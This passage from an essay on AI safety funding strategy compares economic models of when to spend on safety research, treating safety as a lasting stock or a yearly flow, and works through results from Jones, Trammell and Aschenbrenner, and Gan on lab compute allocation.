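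In an abstract on Forethought's *Our research* page, Cotton-Barratt divides automated alignment work into running experiments, working out what people should aim for, and making particular AI systems safer. In another, for the paper on AI tools that he wrote with Vaintrob, the two recommend collecting data on the tasks that AI should learn and securing computing power for key research. With the evidence above, this suggests the following division:

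| Work | What stands in the way of leaving it to later AI | When to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers of experiments with an agreed score | Little, since agents already do this | Mostly later |
| Writing code for tests and monitoring | Little | Mostly later |
| Benchmarks, and methods for checking AI research | Agents can't do useful research without them | Now |
| Data on tasks that AI should learn | Developers need it before they train the AI | Now |
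| Agreements on computing power | Owners may not sell once chips are scarce | Now |
| Security hardware and company habits | Each change takes months or years | Now |
| Deciding what to study and what the results mean | Agents did this badly in 2026 | Now, until agents do it well |

Some work on protection against other disasters also can't wait. A commenter on the forum copy of Manifund's reply mentions growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories, and expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise as AGI approaches. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also argues for early preparation and rejects the idea that people need only align AI and can then leave every other problem to it. So MacAskill would hold back most of a large donor's money but wants other people to start some of the work now.

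The last row of the table is the most disputed. The researcher David Demitri Africa thinks AI can help people brainstorm ways to make a safety concern precise but can't judge whether the precise version captures the right concern. He doesn't expect this to change within 18 months. Since running experiments is getting cheaper, he would stop funding more people to do it and spend heavily on senior researchers with good judgement and the infrastructure they need. In his view, cheaper AI labour changes what a funder should buy this year but gives her little reason to save.

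*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* assumes short timelines and recommends spending $1 billion to $50 billion a year across the field over the next two to three years, partly on finding ways to use AI labour immediately. The upper end looks unrealistic while so few people can judge the results. But Anthropic's study shows that a funder can already buy some automated safety research for a small fraction of what people charge, so waiting longer makes sense only if she expects another large fall in price soon enough to justify the delay. Paying for a few automated projects every year would show her how fast the price is dropping.

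## What changes when safety spending builds a lasting stock

Holding money back for cheaper AI research makes sense only if the gain from waiting exceeds the protection lost in the meantime. That loss depends mostly on whether safety spending works as a flow, which lowers risk only while someone pays for it, or builds a stock, which keeps lowering risk until it is out of date. A short derivation gives the exact condition for waiting in each case.

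Let *h*(*t*) be the hazard in year *t*, *r* the yearly return on saved money, and *q*(*t*) the usefulness of spending, meaning the fraction by which one dollar cuts the hazard. Usefulness grows by *g* a year if funders are becoming less nearsighted as they learn what works, or if research is getting cheaper. The funder wants the best chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, so she tries to make the cumulative hazard as small as possible.

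### When protection stops with the payments

A dollar saved until year *t* becomes (1 + *r*)^*t* dollars. Each of them cuts that year's hazard by the fraction *q*(*t*) and does nothing for any other year, so the saved dollar removes

(1 + *r*)^*t* × *q*(*t*) × *h*(*t*)

of hazard. Waiting one more year increases this product when (1 + *r*)(1 + *g*) × *h*(*t* + 1) is greater than *h*(*t*). A funder who pays for flow should therefore wait for as long as the hazard is rising, and even through a slight fall if interest and learning make up for it. In Gan's 18-month scenario, where the hazard goes from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, a dollar of flow protection does about 255 times as much good at the end as at the start, before any interest.

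A funder who saves a dollar until year 5 doesn't have to discount it for the chance that catastrophe comes first. A cut of 0.001 in the cumulative hazard *H* is worth the same in any year, and *H* already includes the risk of catastrophe before year 5.

Spending in the worst year lowers that year's hazard, so each further dollar there reduces risk by less, and a large budget won't all go to that year. For simplicity, some economic models treat safety as a pure flow, meaning that spending protects people only in the year it is made. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, compares risky AI with a future in which people buy safety by giving up a fraction of their consumption every year forever.

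### When protection lasts

In the stock case, as in Gan's model, the hazard in year *t* is *a*(*t*) × *e*^(−*S*), where *a*(*t*) is the hazard without any safety knowledge and *S* is the stock of that knowledge. The stock shrinks by a fraction *d* each year.

A dollar spent in year *t* adds *q*(*t*) to the stock. That cuts the hazard by the fraction *q*(*t*) in year *t*, by (1 − *d*) times as much the year after, by (1 − *d*)² times as much the year after that, and so on. Adding up the cuts gives *q*(*t*) × *A*(*t*), where

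*A*(*t*) = *h*(*t*) + (1 − *d*) × *h*(*t* + 1) + (1 − *d*)² × *h*(*t* + 2) + …

*A*(*t*) is the hazard still ahead, with later years given less weight because of depreciation. Without depreciation, it is the unweighted total, which is also how Gan values a unit of safety knowledge.

If the funder waits a year, her dollar becomes 1 + *r* dollars, each 1 + *g* times as useful, but *A*(*t* + 1) no longer includes this year's hazard. Since *A*(*t*) = *h*(*t*) + (1 − *d*) × *A*(*t* + 1), a little algebra shows that waiting pays when

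*h*(*t*) / *A*(*t*) < 1 − (1 − *d*) / ((1 + *r*)(1 + *g*)).

For small rates, the right-hand side is close to *r* + *g* + *d*. So waiting is better when the sum of interest, growth in usefulness and depreciation exceeds the share of the remaining hazard that falls in this year. Depreciation favors waiting because knowledge bought later has had less time to go out of date when the worst years arrive.

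The condition assumes that the funder cares only about avoiding the catastrophe and has no other use for leftover money. It also assumes that she knows the hazards, that her spending neither delays AI nor changes what other people spend, and that returns are linear, so her hundredth dollar adds as much to the stock as her first. Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model, which treats research as a stock, does not assume linear returns or a known date.

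Economists have found the same thing in climate policy. Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2018), in *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, concluded that a long-term plan to cut emissions should begin with heavy investment, even if the best carbon price starts low and rises gradually. They explain that clean power plants and public transport last a long time, so their value includes the emissions they will avoid in later years. Anyone who compared only this year's cost with this year's carbon price would invest too little.

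### Five years, worked through

Suppose the hazards over five years are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 percent, and one unit of spending cuts the hazard by 1 percent of its level. If the effect lasts only for the year of the spending, a unit removes 0.01 percentage points in year 1 and 0.16 in year 5, so the funder should wait. If the spending builds a stock that doesn't depreciate, a unit spent in year 1 cuts the hazard in all five years. Those hazards add up to 31 points, so the unit removes 0.31. A unit spent in year 5 removes 0.16, or 0.21 if the money has earned 7 percent a year for four years, so spending early reduces the risk more.

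That result is easy to overturn. If a unit of year-1 work is only half as useful, it removes 0.155 points, and waiting is better. If it is fully useful but the stock depreciates by 15 percent a year, it removes 0.189 points, and waiting is still better.

The first and last years are not the only choices, however. The table shows the points of hazard removed by one unit of today's money, invested at 7 percent until the funder spends it:

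| Year of spending | Hazard | Flow | Stock | Stock, 15% depreciation | Stock, usefulness doubles by year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 0.310 | 0.189 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.021 | 0.321 | 0.225 | 0.191 |
| 3 | 4% | 0.046 | 0.321 | 0.256 | 0.227 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.098 | 0.294 | 0.265 | 0.247 |
| 5 | 16% | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

Even with a stock that never fades, year 1 isn't quite the best year. Only 3 percent of the remaining hazard falls due then, which is less than the interest, so the funder gains a little by waiting until year 2. With depreciation, or with usefulness rising steadily from half to full, the best year is year 4. Year 5 is best only for flow, or for a stock that fades very quickly. If half of the knowledge were lost each year, year 5 would win here too. (Flow is the same thing as a stock that loses everything after one year.)

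Suppose, in the column with 15 percent depreciation, that other people will spend 20 units in year 5 and the year-1 unit makes each of those units 1 percent more effective. That gain is worth a fifth of a unit in year 5, or 0.032 points. It raises the year-1 total from 0.189 to 0.221, which is more than the 0.210 from waiting until year 5 but less than the total from waiting until year 4. For year 1 to beat year 4, the year-1 unit would have to make the later units about 2.4 percent more effective, and year-4 work would have to have no such effect.

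In these sums, each of the 20 units removes 1 percent of the original 16 points. Under the formula for a stock, each unit removes 1 percent of what is left, so the 20 units cut the year-5 hazard to about 13 percent. This lowers the value of a year-5 unit more than that of a year-1 unit. The two values are then almost equal, at 0.172 and 0.173, before counting any help early work gives to later work. A funder who expects others to spend heavily at the last minute therefore has more reason to spend early.

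Timing matters much less for a stock than for a flow, as long as the funder doesn't spend very late. In Gan's scenario, only about 0.3 percent of the cumulative hazard falls in the first month. If we apply the condition above to the scenario's hazards, a funder earning 7 percent a year should wait about four months. But she gains only half a percent from that wait, and she loses about 18 percent if she waits 15 months. If the stock also depreciates by 15 percent a year, the best date moves to about month ten.

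In Gan's model, depreciation depends on progress in AI, so *d* changes over time. It is close to zero while AI models barely improve and high when they improve fast. If half of what a laboratory learns on the first AI model survives to the last one, about 71 percent of what it learns in month 15 survives, because AI models have made half their total progress by then.

Gan also tests the timing of a large effort, a 12-month pause in capability research during which the laboratory moves the freed compute into safety research. The table gives the results for a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed:

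| Usefulness of research by the end | Early knowledge that survives | Best month to start | Fall in risk, starting at once | Fall in risk, best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only when research becomes more useful and early knowledge also fades, and even then it adds about three points. By Gan's formulas, a tripling of usefulness would justify delaying a very short pause. It doesn't justify delaying a long one, because at the initial rate of learning a year of concentrated research already removes about nine tenths of the hazard that follows. More useful research can't reduce that hazard much further, and starting later means going without the extra protection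 until then. A funder with a very large budget is in a similar position, so she can't plan all her spending by finding the best year for a single dollar.

### Why a stock alone doesn't favour early spending

Safety knowledge that lasts is worth more than safety work with a temporary effect only if there is danger during the years it lasts. The fact that it lasts is therefore not enough reason to buy it now.

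Suppose the whole 31 percent risk is known to fall in year 5. A unit of spending in year 1 removes 0.31 percentage points of risk if the stock does not depreciate, and 0.16 if it depreciates by 15 percent a year. The same money invested until year 5 and then spent removes 0.41. None of the remaining hazard falls in the first four years, so any positive interest rate justifies waiting. Apart from depreciation, a stock and a flow have the same value here because only one year matters.

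Early spending makes sense only if something else is true, such as returns diminishing within each year because there are only so many good researchers to hire at a time. With Cook's exponent of 0.3 for research, his 3 percent depreciation, a 7 percent return and the same single known date, the best plan raises spending by about 15 percent a year, so year 1 gets 15 percent of the dollars spent and year 5 gets 26 percent. This plan builds about 2.8 times as much knowledge as spending everything in year 5. If returns diminished less sharply, with an exponent of 0.8, year 1 would get 6 percent and year 5 would get 42 percent.

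Diminishing yearly returns are a good reason to start early, but on their own they don't justify front-loading, or spending a larger share of the budget early than late. Spending shifts away from the end only when the danger is spread out. For a small budget facing hazards of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 percent, with Cook's exponent, the shares of spending, in order, are 20, 22, 23, 21 and 13 percent.

When to spend depends partly on why returns diminish. If each extra unit achieves less because the total stock is already large, as on Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic curve, the funder gains nothing by spreading her spending over several years. Only the total matters, and she can buy more of it by waiting.

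Early knowledge can also make later research more effective. In the single-date case, a saved unit grows to 1.31 units by year 5. If a unit spent in year 1 doesn't fade and makes later work 1 percent more effective, spending it then is better than saving it when people do at least 32 units of later work. The argument gets stronger as the later effort grows, which is also why course setting, changing the direction of a bigger effort, belongs near the beginning. If AI systems are going to do most of the research, the later effort could be enormous. But the funder has to be fairly sure that her early work will help with it, because otherwise the size of the later effort adds nothing to the case for spending early.

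In their main results, Cook and Corlouer assume that existing research neither raises nor lowers what new research spending adds, because they saw reasons for either. A larger body of research splits problems into parts that more people can work on, but it also gives newcomers more to read before they can contribute. When they instead assumed that quadrupling the existing research doubles what a year's spending adds, the best plan was to spend faster.

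Serial depth is a separate reason to start early, as Ord argued, but it only sets a latest starting date. If a method needs three successive one-year steps, a funder can wait until year 3 without losing anything, and her money will have grown by 14 percent. Even if the steps take so long that she must begin at once, the early ones may need only a few people.

Cook and Corlouer's test of "highly serial" research doesn't capture steps that take a fixed time. In their equation, research becomes more expensive as the stock grows, but a funder with enough money can still buy any amount in any year. They found higher spending for serial research and couldn't explain it, but this result isn't evidence about fixed-time steps.

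The last possibility, and probably the most important for AI, is that nobody knows when the danger will come. Suppose it comes once, with a 20 percent chance of falling in each of the five years. The same sum applies, with the probability of each date in place of the hazard. A unit saved at 7 percent and spent in year 2 is worth 0.86 of a unit spent in year 1. This falls to 0.69 in year 3, 0.49 in year 4 and 0.26 in year 5. If the funder waits just one year, there is a 20 percent chance that the money comes too late, which far outweighs the 7 percent she earns.

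If the danger has the same chance *p* of arriving each year, given that it hasn't come yet, the earlier rule for cheaper AI research still holds once interest is added. Waiting is better when (1 + *r*)(1 + *g*)(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, where *r* is the annual return and *g* is the annual growth in usefulness. At a 7 percent return with no growth in usefulness, the break-even chance is 6.5 percent a year, or a median wait of about ten years. If usefulness also grows by 10 percent a year, the break-even median falls to a little over four years. A funder whose median estimate is shorter than the break-even median does better to spend now.

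Depreciation doesn't appear in this version. Knowledge bought next year will fade just as knowledge bought today does, and the danger will look just as far away then as it does now. A high rate of depreciation lowers the value of research at every date without making it better to wait. It favours waiting only when the danger is more concentrated in the future, as in the five-year example. So anyone who argues that funders should save because current safety research will soon be obsolete also needs to argue that the risk is low now and will be higher later, which is reasonable to believe about AI.

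The answer reverses if AGI is far off. In the model in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, donors invest all their capital while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade. They start spending about 3 percent a year once the median arrival date is within a few decades. That fits the rule, since very little of the danger comes in the years when they are saving.

### Knowledge that protects only while someone applies it

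In the simplest mixed case, part of a project's effect lasts and the rest disappears at the end of the year, as with an incident team that also writes up what it learned. In the five-year example, if a fraction *f* of the effect lasts, a unit spent in year 1 removes 0.01 + 0.30*f* points. This beats the 0.21 points from saving the unit until year 5 only if *f* is more than two thirds. As a rough test, a funder who thinks less than two thirds of a project's effect would outlast its funding should probably save the money for the dangerous years, though the threshold depends on how steeply the hazard rises.

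A harder case is knowledge that does nothing unless somebody pays every year to use it. Suppose researchers develop a way to detect deception in AI systems. The method is a stock, but running it on every model in use takes compute and staff, and the protection stops when the checks stop. If *c* is the share of the danger that the checks cover, the hazard is

*a*(*t*) × (1 − *c* + *c* × *e*^(−*S*)).

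With no coverage, the hazard stays at *a*(*t*) however good the method is. With no method, paying for coverage achieves nothing.

Suppose the method halves the hazard wherever people use it, and full coverage costs 2 units a year. Coverage prevents 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 points of hazard in years 1 to 5. Covering all five years costs 10 units and prevents 15.5 points. Covering only the last three costs 6 units and prevents 14 points, about 90 percent as much. So the funder should hold back most of the money for applying the method until the hazard is high. She also has longer to finish the research, because having the method ready in year 1 adds no protection if nobody will apply it before year 3. In that case, the hazard in the first two years doesn't affect the value of the research.

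A funder can be right that research should happen early and still go wrong by spending everything on it. Suppose research has to happen early, application has to happen late, and protection is proportional to research multiplied by application. With 10 units to spend, putting 9 into research and 1 into application gives a product of 9, while an even split gives 25, the maximum. Interest on the half saved for application increases protection but doesn't change the best split. The funder should therefore spend half her budget on research now and save the other half for application.

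How much money a funder should keep back for applying safety research depends on who else will pay for that. An AI company may run a cheap check on its own models, especially if customers or regulators ask for it, and then she can put nearly all her money into research. If the check is expensive or slows the product, she may have to pay for it herself or pay for the political work that makes companies use it.

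Cook and Corlouer didn't model yearly application, but the way they combine research and influence raises a similar problem. Influence over AI developers helps good research get used. With their inputs, funders in 2022 had far more research than influence, even after allowing for how much each matters. When they assumed neither could do much to replace the other, the best plan was to spend quickly to catch up on influence. When they assumed the two were interchangeable, nearly all the money went to research because it was cheaper. A funder who wants to use Cook and Corlouer's spending rates therefore needs a view on whether AI companies would adopt good safety research without being pushed.

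## When published risk models say to spend

A funder should buy protection that lasts only as long as the spending does in the most dangerous years, and should usually buy lasting knowledge somewhat earlier. Economists who model existential risk must first decide which of these safety spending buys, and that decision largely determines their advice on timing. Jones counts only the total that people spend over a decade. Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treat safety as something people pay for again every year. Gan treats it as knowledge that accumulates.

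### A decade treated as one date

In the model behind his finding that 1 percent of GDP a year is usually justified, Jones treats the next *T* years as a single period, and his baseline *T* is 10. People spend a constant share of their income on safety throughout the period. At the end of it, they learn whether AI kills everyone. The chance that it does is

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*) × *δ*₀ + *φ* × *δ*₀ × *e*^(−*αNx*)

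Here *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending, and *φ* is the fraction of it that spending can remove. *N* is the number of people, *x* is what each of them spends over the period, and *α* measures how well the spending works. In the baseline, *δ*₀ is 1 percent and *φ* is one half. Spending one year's GDP would halve the removable risk, and each further year's GDP would halve it again.

With these numbers, the best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year. Over ten years, that spending adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and cuts the risk from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent. The best share is so high because American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average person consumes in a year. If the risk without spending is 0.5 percent, the best share falls to 8.3 percent. Jones also drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, such as 0 to 2 percent for the risk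 and 5 to 20 years for the period. Across these draws, the best share averaged more than 8 percent of GDP.

Risk in this model depends only on total spending, *Nx*, so the model gives a total to spend but no best time to spend it. Spending 15.8 percent every year for ten years gives the same risk as spending 31.6 percent for five years and nothing for the other five, in either order. Timing doesn't matter because the model assumes that the danger comes at the end of the period, that safety knowledge doesn't go out of date, and that unspent money earns nothing in the meantime.

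The economist Danial Lashkari has called for a dynamic version of the model. Even a crude one shows how much the order of payments can matter. Suppose we keep the baseline numbers but spread the 1 percent risk evenly over the ten years. Spending can either build a stock that never fades or work as a flow, with the flow scaled so that even spending has the same effect as in the original model. The table gives the risk that remains:

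| Same total, spent | Jones's model | Stock, danger spread evenly | Flow, danger spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over ten years | 0.67% | 0.80% | 0.67% |
| In the first five years | 0.67% | 0.74% | 0.78% |
| In the last five years | 0.67% | 0.90% | 0.78% |

With a stock, spending in the first five years removes more than two and a half times as much risk as spending the same money in the last five. With a flow, the order doesn't matter here, and an even spread is best because each year is equally dangerous and returns diminish within each year.

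The date of the danger does affect the original model in one way, through *T*. A society that expects the danger sooner should spend more each year but less in total. Solving Jones's equations with the other inputs unchanged gives a best share of about 17 percent of GDP a year if the danger is 5 years away and about 10 percent if it is 20 years away. The total rises from about 0.85 years of GDP to about 2, because a society with longer to prepare can buy more protection.

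### Spending more as the world gets richer

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner last revised in January 2026, better technology makes people richer and can also make the world more dangerous. At any time, people can give up some consumption to lower the hazard rate at that moment. The protection ends when they stop, so all of it is safety flow.

The sacrifice grows as society gets richer, for two reasons. An extra dollar of consumption matters less to rich people than to poor ones, so they lose less by giving it up. A richer future is also worth more, so people have more to lose in a catastrophe.

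A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose technology is at level *A*, people consume a fraction *x* of what they could produce, and the hazard rate is proportional to *A* × *x*². Suppose also that an extra unit of consumption is worth a quarter as much whenever consumption doubles, and that the value of the future stays constant. Below some level of technology, which we can call 1, people do best to consume everything. Above it, the best *x* falls in proportion to *A*^(−2/3):

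| Technology | Share consumed | Consumption | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 6% | 4 | 0.25 |

The hazard rises while people are too poor to want to pay for safety, and falls once they start paying. The numbers are chosen to be easy to check, so the sacrifices are far larger than anyone would expect in practice. But people are willing to make them because consumption keeps growing throughout. Jones calls the dangerous period a "time of perils", when people are advanced enough to face high risk but not rich enough to spend enough on reducing it.

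Most safety spending therefore comes late in this kind of model, though how late depends on growth. If technology improves twice as fast, society spends half as long at each level of technology. In the example, that halves the cumulative hazard and brings the high-spending years forward. Faster growth doesn't reduce the danger from progress itself, such as an accident while training a more powerful AI system, because society still has to take the same steps.

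The advice is more useful to a government than to a donor. A government that taxes people to pay for safety has to consider how much they will miss the money, which will be less when they are richer. A donor who has already set money aside for AI safety isn't giving up consumption when she spends it. She is choosing between safety now and safety later, so she has no reason to wait until people are richer. The only part of the model that still applies to her is the flow, which is worth most when the hazard is highest.

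Gan summarises Aschenbrenner's own 2020 paper, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, as a model that divides scientists between work on consumption and work on a stock of safety technology. As society gets richer, the best plan moves more scientists into safety, as long as extra consumption loses its value quickly enough. This holds even if safety technology lasts, which might seem a reason to work on it first. The danger in such a model doesn't end on a particular date, so research done late still has plenty of future risk to reduce. This fits the earlier finding that lasting knowledge is a reason to spend early only when much of the danger falls in the years just ahead.

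### A laboratory that spends on safety first

Gan reaches the opposite conclusion for the laboratory in the 18-month scenario. At full speed, that laboratory uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, and it runs a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Both of Gan's papers are single-author working papers, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code. The papers' results follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements.

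The hazard has two parts, which are equal when development runs at full speed. State risk is the danger of having a model of a given strength in the world, and it builds up every month the model is there. Step risk is the danger of moving to a stronger model, and it depends on how much stronger the new model is, not on how long the move takes. If a laboratory slows down and learns nothing in the extra time, it adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

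Slowing down can still be worthwhile because of the safety yield, Gan's term for the safety knowledge that a month of research adds at the usual 5 percent share. In the scenario it is 0.086, which corresponds to the 8.3 percent cut in later hazard mentioned earlier. Suppose the laboratory pauses for a month at the start, continues its safety research and then resumes its original path. The first model is weak, so an extra month with it adds only about 0.002 to the cumulative hazard. The month's research removes about 0.119 of the 1.386 still to come, for a net saving of 0.117. By month 15.9, such a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is dangerous and little hazard remains for the research to reduce.

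Gan then asks how a laboratory should divide its compute if it can't slow capability research at all. Any extra safety compute has to come from customers, who may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The best rules for using that allowance are:

| Safety share of compute | Chance of catastrophe | Chance in the milder case |
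|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| 25.8% for 12 months, then 5% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by month 15 | 51.0% | 13.8% |

The milder case starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and assumes the same proportional benefit from research. Gan doesn't report the 14.2 percent, but it follows from the same scaling. In the main case, adding safety compute at a constant share lowers the risk by about 17 points, and moving it earlier lowers it by nearly 7 more. Also letting the laboratory slow capability research would lower it by less than one more point.

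The last rule leaves safety research with only its usual 5 percent in the final three months, when three quarters of the danger would occur if development ran at full speed. This makes sense if the early research has already made those months less dangerous. Customers also lose less when the laboratory takes compute from them early, because it has fewer chips and weaker models at that point.

With a larger allowance, the laboratory should slow capability research too. If customers may lose 34.5 percent of the value, the best rule cuts capability research most at the beginning and restores it after roughly nine months, when capability is 15 percent of the way to its final level. An early cut gives safety research more time before every later model arrives, and it prolongs exposure to state risk while that risk is still low.

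### Why the ratio falls

Gan's result is about the ratio of safety compute to customer compute. At the best allocation, a little more compute does as much good in safety research as it does for customers. The ratio then changes each month at the rate

2*g* − 2*λ*/*A* − *G* + 2*r* − *q*

where *g* is the monthly growth of the safety yield, *λ*/*A* is the share of the remaining hazard that falls in this month, and *G* is the growth of compute. The discount rate is *r*, and *q* is the growth in the quality of the models that customers use. The first version of the scenario has a constant yield, so *g* is zero. Using the full-speed hazards, the other terms are roughly:

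| Monthly effect on the ratio | At the start | At month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the danger has passed | −0.7% | −6% |
| Compute grows, so customers get more from each share | −11.6% | −11.6% |
| Models improve, so customers get more from each chip | −2.8% | −11.4% |
| Customers care slightly less about later services | +0.5% | +0.5% |
| Total | about −15% | about −28% |

At the start, nearly all of the push towards early safety work comes from customers, who lose more from each cut as compute and model quality grow. Very little comes from the lasting value of knowledge. A charitable funder has no customers, so she can't apply this result to her own budget. Under the earlier rule for a stock, she should wait about four months.

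Gan gives three reasons why the growth models give the opposite result, and we can use the formula to see how much each one matters.

In the growth models, extra consumption is worth less as people get richer. Gan values customers' services at the square root of their quantity and weights that value equally at every date, so a fixed share of compute becomes more valuable as the laboratory grows. If the value rose only with the logarithm of the quantity, the two customer terms would disappear, and for a constant customer share the ratio would fall by just 0.2 percent a month at the start. In discussing who should pay for safety, Gan cites short-run estimates of how demand for language models responds to price. These estimates imply that the value rises roughly with the logarithm, which also counts against strong front-loading. Demand may respond more in the long run, which would bring the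 value closer to Gan's square root.

The danger in Gan's scenario also ends after 18 months, so the remaining hazard shrinks to zero by then. If some danger continued, later safety research would keep more of its value and the ratio would fall more slowly, though it would still fall if the yield were constant.

Finally, the rate of learning in the scenario's safety research depends on its share of compute, not on the total amount. A laboratory that devotes 5 percent of its chips to safety learns no faster when it has eight times as many chips. This is hard to believe for research that consists mostly of running experiments. Gan also works out a case in which the part of learning that needs compute grows with the square root of total compute. The growth of compute then cancels out. The ratio falls by about 3 percent a month at the start instead of 15, and by about 17 percent a month in month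 12 instead of 28.

The case for putting safety ahead of customers therefore holds under each of these changes alone, but it is often much weaker than in the main version. Two changes together could remove it at the start of the period.

### Shares fall while chips rise

The amount of compute spent on safety can rise even as its share falls, if total compute grows fast enough. Suppose a laboratory starts with 1 unit of compute, doubles it every six months, and follows the rule that gives safety 25.8 percent of compute for 12 months and 5 percent afterwards. Safety research uses 0.26 units at the start and 1.03 just before the switch. It drops to 0.20 right after the switch, then doubles to 0.40 by month 18, about 1.5 times its starting level.

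| Months | Part of all safety compute | Part of the danger at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 26% | 3% |
| 6–12 | 52% | 8% |
| 12–18 | 21% | 89% |

About four fifths of the safety compute is used in the first 12 months, while nearly nine tenths of the danger comes in the last six. Compute use is front-loaded if we compare those two periods. But the first nine months use slightly less than half of the total, and use is heaviest in the middle period.

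An auditor checking whether a laboratory is keeping a promise would see the number of chips used for safety research grow fourfold over the first year, while safety's share of the chips stayed the same. After the switch, both the number and the share would fall suddenly, just as the models became most dangerous. The same drop would appear if the laboratory had lost interest in safety, so the auditor would also need to know what the earlier research had achieved.

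The rule also requires a large change on the first day, from 5 percent to more than 25 percent. Anthropic estimates that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. Gan's model assumes that a laboratory can multiply that share at once, without first hiring people who can use the chips well. If training new hires takes six months, some of the compute spent at the best time would go to poor experiments, which is a reason to recruit before the 18 months begin.

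### When stronger models make better safety research

The safety yield may rise as models improve. In his September 2026 essay on pacing AI, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, and that AI agents can now do some of it cheaply. A rising yield is the strongest reason for a laboratory to save its safety compute for later.

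Gan shows that the yield has to rise more than 3.16-fold over the 18 months for the ratio to rise at any point. A threefold rise, the largest Gan tested, never reverses the result. The 3.16 figure is a minimum because it leaves out the growth of compute and the danger that passes while the laboratory waits. When we put the full-speed hazards into the formula, the yield has to rise about sixteenfold before the ratio rises even briefly.

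The required rise is much smaller if learning depends on the amount of compute. Under Gan's square-root version, a rise of about 3.4-fold is enough for the ratio to increase at the start. With a tenfold rise, the ratio would keep increasing until about month 15, and the best plan would be to hold back safety compute relative to customers for most of the period. So whether a tenfold improvement is a reason to wait depends on whether safety researchers would learn more with eight times as many chips. Gan treats the share-based version as the baseline, and nobody has evidence to choose between the two.

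In Gan's tests, a laboratory would gain little by waiting to find out how productive its safety research is. Gan compared a constant rule chosen in advance with the best constant rule for a laboratory that already knows how its research works. In the ten versions where safety research doesn't also advance capability, the rule chosen in advance was at most 0.28 points worse. These versions included research at a quarter or half of the expected yield, and research that loses half its value by the end. The laboratory couldn't change its share as it learned, so the tests don't measure what a flexible plan would gain.

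Low productivity has a much larger effect on the remaining risk. If the yield is a quarter of what was expected and the dangers are unchanged, the risk at full speed is 97.9 percent, and raising the safety share to 14.5 percent lowers it only to 96.8 percent.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the risk. One rule in Gan's other paper leaves capability research 7.7 percent of compute and delays the end of the period by a year. When safety research is useless, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory then passes through the dangerous levels faster. The benefit disappears if the pause starts after month 12.8, and it depends on each step being no more dangerous when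 the laboratory moves twice as fast. People who worry about a sudden burst of progress after a pause doubt that this holds.

### Safety work that also makes models stronger

Some safety research also improves capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. Gan tests a case in which a unit of compute used for safety research advances capability a fifth as much as a unit used for capability research.

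The effect on risk is small for customer-funded safety. With a constant safety share of 14.5 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 58.7 percent instead of 58.1 percent. When safety gets 25.8 percent of compute, capability advances about 4 percent faster than at full speed. The stronger models arrive a little sooner, which leaves slightly less time for research, but they also serve customers better. The laboratory could therefore do more safety work than it had planned. Gan finds that a laboratory that knew this in advance could lower its risk by more than 5 further percentage points.

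Pauses lose more of their benefit to the overlap. A laboratory that stops capability research and moves the compute to safety has 55 percent of its chips on safety work. By Gan's formula, capability then still advances at about 46 percent of its normal speed. In Gan's comparison, in which each rule may delay development by up to a year, such a pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 54.8 percentage points without the overlap and by 48.7 points with it. A cap on the monthly hazard cuts the chance by 10.5 points without the overlap but raises it by 23.9 points with it.

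Gan's proof that safety should come early doesn't cover safety work that also strengthens models. Doing that work early has a drawback, because it brings the dangerous months forward, but it also improves customers' services sooner, which pays for more safety. Gan tested this overlap only with constant shares and with separate rules such as pauses, so the best schedule could be flatter than the main scenario's.

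Nobody knows how large the overlap is. Anthropic's 6 percent figure relies on staff labelling their work as best they could, and the company plans its compute as a single pool instead of tracking each use. Until laboratories keep better records, a cautious laboratory that wants to start early could begin with the safety work least likely to improve its models, such as building tests for deception. It could leave training methods that also raise performance until it knows how they affect the pace of progress.

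## What early safety work and field-building turned out to be worth

Models that treat safety as a stock need an estimate of how much early research still protects people years later, and most estimates, like Cook's 3 percent annual depreciation, are guesses. Nobody seems to have published a measure that could test them, such as a citation half-life for safety papers or a survey of which early work researchers still use. But enough years have passed to see what became of a few well-known projects.

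### A training method from 2017

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a program could learn a task from a person's preferences, without anyone writing down the goal. The person watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. A model learned to predict these choices, and the program practised until it scored highly on the model's predictions. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices.

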